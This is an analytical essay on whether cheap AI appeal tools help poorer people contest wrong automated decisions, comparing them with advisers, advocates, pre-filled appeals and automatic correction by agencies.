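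When both sides use AI, each may have to do more work to get the same result. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives this as one reason AI may not lower the cost of getting what people want from the law. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology explains that legal outcomes often depend on which side's work is better, so neither side gains when both improve. This argument is strongest where two parties argue before a judge and weaker where a reviewer applies a fixed rule. If an insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy and a clinic's notes prove that the patient had seven, a better-written refusal shouldn't change the result.

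### Repeat players and one-shotters

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that organisations that litigate regularly ("repeat players") have lasting advantages over people who rarely do ("one-shotters"). An insurer handles thousands of similar claims and risks little on any one of them, whereas an injured driver may have a single claim that matters a great deal.

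Several of repeat players' advantages come from experience. They write the contracts and forms, know what records to keep and have specialists available, so each new case takes them little extra work. They also get to know the officials. Galanter cites a study of a small claims court where the clerk scheduled frequent creditors' cases together and seemed more receptive to their accounts than to those of debtors, who were strangers.

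Repeat players also benefit from caring about future cases as well as the current one. They can accept losing some cases if their approach works better overall. They have a reason to settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so that courts mostly set precedents in their favour. One-shotters usually accept a settlement, because they gain nothing from a precedent. The Australian government's handling of Robodebt fits this account, since it did not appeal the early tribunal rulings or let the first court case reach a judgment.

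Frequent dealings with an agency do not bring these advantages without money and staff. Galanter noted that people on welfare deal with the same agency month after month but can afford at most one legal challenge.

| Repeat player's advantage | Likely effect of cheap AI |
|---|---|
| Knowing the rules and procedure | Shrinks, if the tool is accurate |
| Low cost of each new case | Shrinks for letters, less for hearings |
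| Writing the contract or form | Stays |
| Knowing the officials | Stays |
| Being able to lose one case | Stays |
| Choosing which cases reach a ruling | Stays, or grows with better predictions |
| Records of earlier cases | Grows, because software can learn from them |

Following the same logic, ArentFox Schiff tells businesses that cases written with AI will cost more to defend, but that they should still fight meritless ones because a reputation for settling could cost more in the long run. It also suggests watching for invented citations, so that they can use the new court rules against the other side. These rules, meant to protect courts from bad filings, thus give companies another way to defeat people without lawyers.

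TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) similarly warns that AI may entrench repeat players and well-funded litigants before courts work out how to respond. The warning is about US Supreme Court cases, the most expensive litigation in the country, where poorer people's main disadvantage was never weak drafting.

Cheap AI probably reduces these advantages most in simple written appeals, where a person mainly needs to know the rule and supply the right document. It does much less in court, where the other side can answer, delay or settle. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary from a British advice charity, describes Galanter's interest in co-ordinated action by one-shotters. People who share the reasons and results of their appeals can learn which arguments work against a particular insurer, as the insurer already does.

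### Can more appeals lead to better decisions?

A large number of valid appeals could instead make wrong decisions expensive enough that institutions make fewer of them. That would also help people who never appeal, who tend to be poorer.

Whether more appeals lead an agency or insurer to make fewer mistakes depends on what each mistake costs it. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 scan. Paying a nurse $50 to read the patient's notes would have prevented the error, bringing the total cost to $1,050. If every appeal succeeds and adds $200 in staff time, a wrong refusal costs the insurer $120 on average when 10% of patients appeal and $960 when 80% do. Refusing stays cheaper until about 88% of patients appeal. A $500 penalty for each reversed refusal would lower that threshold to about 62%.

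An agency that does not profit from refusals has a stronger reason to change. If its managers worry only about staff costs, the $50 check is worth it once more than 25% of people appeal. But any institution can also respond by making appeals harder, which may be cheaper than making better decisions. Many measures that tribunals and courts adopted in 2025 and 2026 reduce claims or speed them up instead of preventing disputes, partly because these bodies do not control the original decisions.

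The hopeful view has some historical support. Galanter suggested that large numbers of claims by individuals against organisations can turn into routine administration if the organisations see an advantage and the individuals don't lose out. His examples were workers' compensation schemes, which replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries, and the move towards no-fault car insurance, which pays people without a dispute over blame. Both required new laws as well as many claims.

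Recent examples are less clear, and the closest comes from the English council ombudsman. In 2025–26, the number of complaints that councils had already put right before the ombudsman looked at them rose 20%, which the ombudsman takes as a sign that councils are handling complaints better. But total complaints rose 33%, so the share that councils had already put right fell. The figure also doesn't show whether councils made fewer mistakes in the first place.

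Changes that helped people who had not appealed have usually come from a few cases that exposed a general fault, as with England's speed cameras and Robodebt. There is no clear example yet of an AI-driven rise in appeals leading an institution to make fewer wrong decisions.

An ombudsman can turn individual complaints into general improvements by recommending changes to a council's procedures. Local Government Lawyer reported that in one earlier year the English ombudsman received 15,488 complaints and enquiries and made 2,412 such recommendations, and that councils complied in 99.3% of cases. But these improvements also depend on investigators' time. The ombudsman carries out about 4,400 detailed investigations a year, so thousands of extra complaints lead to few extra recommendations unless it can investigate more of them or choose the ones that reveal a shared fault.

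## Choosing how to deliver help

An ombudsman who traces a complaint to a faulty procedure can get a council to fix it for people who never complained, with no effort on their part. With a free chatbot, people still have to notice the decision, look for help, supply the facts and see the appeal through. The table lists six ways to help people contest automated decisions, starting with the one that requires the most effort from the person. The costs are rough estimates that assume $40 an hour for staff time and about a dollar for a letter.

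| Way of helping | What it removes | What it leaves to the person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service AI tool | Most of the understanding and writing | Finding the tool, records, hearing, waiting | Under $1 |
| AI tool offered in the notice | The same, and the search for a tool | Opening the notice, records, hearing, waiting | About $1 |
| Adviser who uses AI | Understanding, judging the odds, writing | Finding the adviser, records, waiting | $40–80 |
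| Human advocate | Also getting records, filing and chasing replies | Waiting | $200 or more |
| Pre-filled appeal | Everything between the notice and the signature | Opening the letter, signing, waiting | About $2 |
| Correction without appeal | Every step | Checking that the refund arrives | About $2, plus the refund |

Help that costs little per person can still cost much more per corrected error. The letter that Dallas County homeowners received in 2020 led to about 3.5 more appeals per 100 households. If 70% of those appeals succeeded and each letter cost a dollar, each extra correction cost about $41. An advocate who costs $40 an hour, spends five hours on each case and wins 80% of them would cost $250 per correction.

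### Tools people look for, and tools that come with the decision

A self-service tool helps only people who think of using it. Poorer households use AI less than richer ones, and few people have used it for a dispute. People who never look for help don't appear in a tool's usage figures, so its provider can easily overlook them.

Chien and Kim (2025) are more hopeful in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*. They argue that tools directed by legal aid lawyers could greatly increase the number of people who get help, and they suggest a voluntary certificate for good tools. A certificate would protect people from another DoNotPay, but they wouldn't learn from it that a decision against them was wrong.

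An agency can spare people from searching for a tool by linking to one in its decision notice or on its website. Few US agencies seem to do this for food benefits. A study that Rutgers publicised found that food benefit websites rarely offer chatbots or help in Spanish.

Another option is to put the tool where people first see that something is wrong. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a small test by Propel, whose app serves people on food benefits. A chatbot helped people whose benefits had not arrived that month work out why and what to do next. When one user switched to Haitian Creole, the chatbot did too. Guarino, who worked on the test, reports that users generally liked the chatbot, but that is weak evidence that they got their benefits back. Staff could deal with any case that needed a person, which would be harder with thousands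 of users.

A link in the notice doesn't help people who don't open the envelope. In New York, an earlier reminder raised responses among the least responsive drivers by only about one percentage point. An agency also has little reason to make its tool good at finding grounds to cancel its own decisions, so a legal aid office or another independent body would be a better choice to run it.

### AI for advice workers

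Legal aid offices and advice charities mostly serve people on low incomes, so when AI makes their staff better or faster, poorer people get nearly all of the benefit. A chatbot open to everyone isn't targeted in this way.

The best evidence comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the others saw suggestions from a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set in advance at levels from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the answers right, while those with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, got 76%.

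Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, people working alone were right 38% of the time, compared with about 73% after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. By these figures, a chatbot improves advice on such questions if it is right more than about a third of the time. Caseworkers already got most of the easy questions right, so a correct suggestion raised their accuracy by only about 10 points, while a wrong one lowered it by at least 45. On those questions, a chatbot would have to be right more than about 80% of the time to help, though this threshold is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions, but only 76% on a sample of them that it had to answer in its own words.

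Caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy also had almost no relationship to how accurate it was. An office would therefore do better to tell staff when to use the chatbot, such as for unfamiliar rules, than to leave it to their judgement.

The trial found no time savings. Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so an office with such a chatbot might give better advice but would not see more people. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a headline 40% improvement in accuracy from the same trial, which is the average gain of 21 percentage points divided by the 49% that caseworkers scored alone. The paper also describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations, in which use was light. About 65% used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, or one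 a week, and use declined over time.

AI seems to save more time on paperwork. The UK's Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, tested a tool that drafts the letter confirming what an adviser told a client. According to the charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, more than 45% of over 500 letters were ready to send and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. In the legal aid study, Chien and Kim gave 91 people paid AI tools for one or two months, and 90% of them reported higher productivity. But the study had no comparison group without AI, and self-reported gains can be wrong. The Colorado officials who decided unemployment claims also liked their AI tool, though it didn't make them faster.

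Citizens Advice, a British network of advice charities, is more cautious with its assistant, Caddy. Clients always speak to a human, and a supervisor reviews every answer before the adviser uses it, according to Stanford Law School. In an early trial, about 80% of the answers needed no changes. The review guards against the kind of wrong suggestions that misled caseworkers in Los Angeles, but it takes up experienced staff's time.

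### Human advocates

An advocate can take over steps that neither a chatbot nor an adviser usually does, such as getting a doctor's evidence or repeatedly phoning the insurer. *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care Among People Who are Low-Income* (Frazier, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) examines a New York City programme that did this for public housing residents in Harlem. Between 2014 and 2017 its advocates helped 591 people, of whom 150 had insurance but still had trouble paying for care. Among those who gave their income, 56% lived in households with less than $15,000 a year.

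The advocates resolved 81% of 22 service denials and 94% of 36 billing errors. In one case, an insurer had refused a special prosthetic for a woman's knee surgery. The advocate found that the provider had used the wrong billing code. The provider resubmitted the request, and the woman had her operation. A chatbot working from the refusal letter would probably have drafted an appeal about her medical need rather than the billing code. In another case, an advocate gathered an orthodontist's evidence for a 14-year-old whose Medicaid plan had refused him braces. The appeal failed, so the advocate found the family a $3,004 charity grant.

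The 81% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 22 denials, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Frazier and colleagues also had no comparison group, and they counted a problem as resolved if the advocate supplied information that led to a solution, so the figure is not an overturn rate. But nearly nine in ten denials stood in the insurance claims that Horný's team studied, so the advocates probably helped a great deal even if the Harlem clients had unusually strong cases.

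Part of the reason may be how clients found the advocates. Community health workers, some of them from the neighbourhood, already visited residents about conditions such as asthma and diabetes, and referred anyone with an insurance problem. Residents therefore did not have to know that they had a right to appeal. Advocates met them at home or in a community centre.

This kind of help is hard to expand. The programme handled 22 denials in three years. Consumer assistance programmes do similar work in 31 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Federal grants helped them recover more than $18 million for patients in the first year, but that funding has ended. Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million in 2021. At $250 per correction, an advocate is worth the money for a refused $1,000 scan but not for a $60 parking ticket, which the city could cancel for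 less.

### Pre-filled appeals

In a pre-filled appeal, an agency or charity completes the form from existing records and the person only has to check and sign it. There is little evidence on how well this works. The closest test is the Dallas letter with its ready-made argument, and most owners who got it still did not file. A form that needed only a signature might do better. Nava, the company behind the Los Angeles chatbot, is piloting an assistant that fills in forms from existing data, but for benefit applications rather than appeals.

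The main weakness of sending people completed appeal forms is that an agency that knows enough to fill in the form usually knows enough to cancel the decision. Chicago's own records contradicted 475,106 parking tickets. If the city had sent each driver a completed form and 40% had signed, about 285,000 wrong tickets would still have stood.

Asking for a signature is reasonable when the records don't settle a fact. HMRC's travel data did not show whether a parent had come home by ferry, so it could have sent a form with the flight details filled in and one question. But people may sign without reading, so a mistake in the records becomes a false statement in their name.

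### Correction without an appeal

Agencies have corrected a whole class of speed-camera decisions at once in several cases. In *Traffic Police To Void Demerit Points And Issue Refunds For Speeding Tickets* (2026), the Singapore Police Force announced that it was cancelling 1,523 tickets. A contractor replacing hardware had set three cameras on an expressway to a limit of 70 km/h instead of 80. The police found the mistake in a regular audit about a week after the last wrong ticket, and drivers did not have to do anything to get their money back.

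Similar cases have come up elsewhere:

- In Ireland, authorities invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences after faults in two cameras, as Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported from the state auditor's findings.
- In Colorado Springs, police discovered more than 2,000 wrong citations after a software update charged drivers twice, according to Blyn (2026), in *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*.
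- In Philadelphia, the parking authority refunded more than $1.2 million to over 12,000 drivers because of a problem with signs, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia Parking Authority refunds more than $1 million in speed camera violations*.

These refunds can reach people who never opened the notice, including many who would never have appealed. They can still miss people who have moved or have no bank account, and those people are more likely to be poor.

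Correcting a whole class of cases can also forgive people who broke the rules. Fewer than 0.1% of activations on England's lagging speed cameras were false. But police chiefs told forces to cancel cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them, according to *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament by the minister Lightwood. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, though most had presumably been speeding.

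Agencies can also use AI to look for errors in decisions that need more judgement than enforcing a speed limit. Magesh and colleagues mention that the US Social Security Administration uses it to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review, but they do not say how many refusals this has reversed. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, has recommended that agencies with large caseloads consider such tools.

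Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food benefit refusals are incorrect, though this probably includes procedural mistakes, such as a faulty notice, as well as refusals of people who qualified. Quality reviewers already check random samples of unemployment decisions every quarter. An agency can use a sample to estimate how many people it has wronged, but can identify only those in the sample. Software that screened every refusal could identify the rest.

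Courts could do something similar for people who never respond to a lawsuit. If a defendant does not answer, the court can enter a default judgment, in which the other side wins without a contest. Staff have to check that the case meets the legal requirements for this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helps with these checks. When reviewers using it found that a requirement was met, they were at least as likely to be right as reviewers without it, for all seven requirements. For six of the seven, they also found at least as many of the cases that met the requirement. Some reviewers trusted the assistant too much, but they caught most of its mistakes. This could help tenants and debtors who miss a deadline, as long as courts act on what the reviewers find.

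Preventing wrong refusals requires no action from patients. At least ten US states exempt doctors from some prior authorizations once insurers have approved enough of their past requests. However, insurers deny more claims from doctors who treat many low-income patients, so these doctors may qualify less often, and the exemptions could help richer patients first.

### What decides whether an institution corrects its own errors

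Institutions seem most willing to give refunds when the fault is mechanical, everyone affected has the same claim and the amounts are small. All the camera cases fit this description. It also helps if the institution can blame someone else. A contractor caused Singapore's error, and Lightwood pointed out that England's problem began with an upgrade under the previous government. By contrast, the Australian government defended Robodebt, where far more money was at stake, until the courts forced it to stop.

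An insurer saves money when nobody appeals a wrong refusal, so it has little reason to look for such errors. Agencies have also used automation mainly to find errors that cost them money. A system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. Agencies could put the same technical effort into finding people they have underpaid, but managers usually face more criticism for fraud than for missed payments. That could change if an auditor, a court or a law required agencies to extend a successful appeal to everyone affected by the same error.

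In Western Australia, corrections to fines from AI cameras go mostly to people who ask. The cameras began issuing fines for seatbelt offences in October 2025. In six months they led to more than 53,000 fines worth over A$29 million, and officials withdrew about 2,050 of them, according to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*. WhichCar reports that an official checks every image before a fine goes out and again if the driver requests a review. Most reviews succeeded, so either the first check was poor or drivers supplied facts that the image did not show.

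In September 2026 the opposition's road safety spokesperson, Julie Freeman, asked about the thousands of drivers who had simply paid. Her press release, *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026), says they are watching others have identical fines withdrawn. Freeman is a political opponent of the government, and the fines may not be identical. Many involved passengers, and whether a driver could have known that a child had slipped out of a belt depends on the journey. AAP News' *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that the state's road safety minister expressed some sympathy with these drivers and said the Road Safety Commissioner would review all infringements. Officials could at least review paid fines with the same kind of photograph as the withdrawn ones.

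### What individual appeals can still do

The seatbelt fines illustrate the main argument against replacing appeals with automatic correction. An agency can correct only what it can see, and its own records often caused the error. No check of HMRC's travel data would have found Maria's journey home. The boy's case for braces depended on his pain and his trouble concentrating at school.

Appeals also give people a hearing, which some value even if they lose, and do not depend on an agency's goodwill. A new minister can quietly end an audit programme, but removing a right to appeal usually requires a change in the law.

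Individual challenges can also expose a shared fault, as with England's cameras. In New Zealand, a motorist complained that a camera van near Auckland stood too close to the point where the limit drops from 80 to 50 km/h. Police agreed that the site broke their own rule requiring a distance of at least 200 metres, and began reviewing up to 650 tickets worth about NZ$50,000, according to 1News' *Speeding fines of $50,000 to be paid back after camera error* (2025). Without the complaint, those drivers would probably have lost their money.

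These are strong reasons to keep appeals, but they do little to justify relying on appeals to fix errors that an agency can find itself. Automatic correction would also take the simplest cases out of the queue, leaving hearing officers more time for cases that depend on unusual facts.

### Fines scaled to income

A city can also reduce the harm from errors it fails to correct. Sutton and Tilahun recommended that Chicago scale its fines to ability to pay and lower base fines for less dangerous offences. Finland sets fines for serious speeding according to the driver's daily income.

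Income-based fines make a wrong fine less damaging, but they can also reduce the incentive to contest it. With an AI tool, the Chicago driver in the earlier example needed a 16% chance of winning to make contesting a $60 ticket worthwhile. If the city cut this driver's fine to $20, the threshold would rise to 47%, because writing the letter would take just as long. Poorer drivers might then contest fewer wrong fines, which would widen the gap in correction rates even though those drivers would be better off.

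Drivers may also have to prove their income, which adds another form for people who already struggle with paperwork. A city could avoid this by automatically giving the lower rate to anyone who receives food benefits or Medicaid, if the law allows the data sharing.

### A city's choice

The numbers in this example are invented. A city's speed cameras issue 10,000 wrong fines a year, 4,000 to poorer drivers and 6,000 to others. Of the poorer drivers, 4% contest their fines, compared with 10% of the others, and 60% of those who contest win. The city has $200,000 a year to spend on the problem.

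The agency could put a link to an AI appeal tool in every notice, which would raise the shares of drivers who contest to 10% and 22%, and hire staff for the extra hearings. Or it could hire analysts to compare every fine with its records of speed limits, signs and camera tests, and cancel the fines that don't match. Suppose this check catches half of the wrong fines in each group, and drivers contest the rest at current rates.

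| | No change | AI tool in the notice | Records check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, poorer drivers | 96 | 240 | 2,048 |
| Errors corrected, other drivers | 360 | 792 | 3,180 |
| Correction rate, poorer drivers | 2.4% | 6.0% | 51.2% |
| Correction rate, other drivers | 6.0% | 13.2% | 53.0% |
| Gap | 3.6 points | 7.2 points | 1.8 points |

The appeal tool corrects 144 more errors among poorer drivers but doubles the gap between richer and poorer drivers, while the check corrects 1,952 more and halves the gap. Even if the check caught only about 4% of the wrong fines, it would correct as many errors for poorer drivers as the tool.

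The cost of refunds might change the city's view of the check. If each fine is $100, the city would give up $500,000 a year in fines that drivers never owed. If refunds had to come out of the same $200,000 and the check cost $100,000, the city could refund only 1,000 fines, about 400 of them to poorer drivers. That is still far more than the tool achieves.

The answer could be different for seatbelt fines like Western Australia's, where the city's records might reveal almost no errors. Before choosing, the city could investigate 500 randomly selected fines, including ones drivers had paid, and count how many of the wrong ones it could have found from its records.
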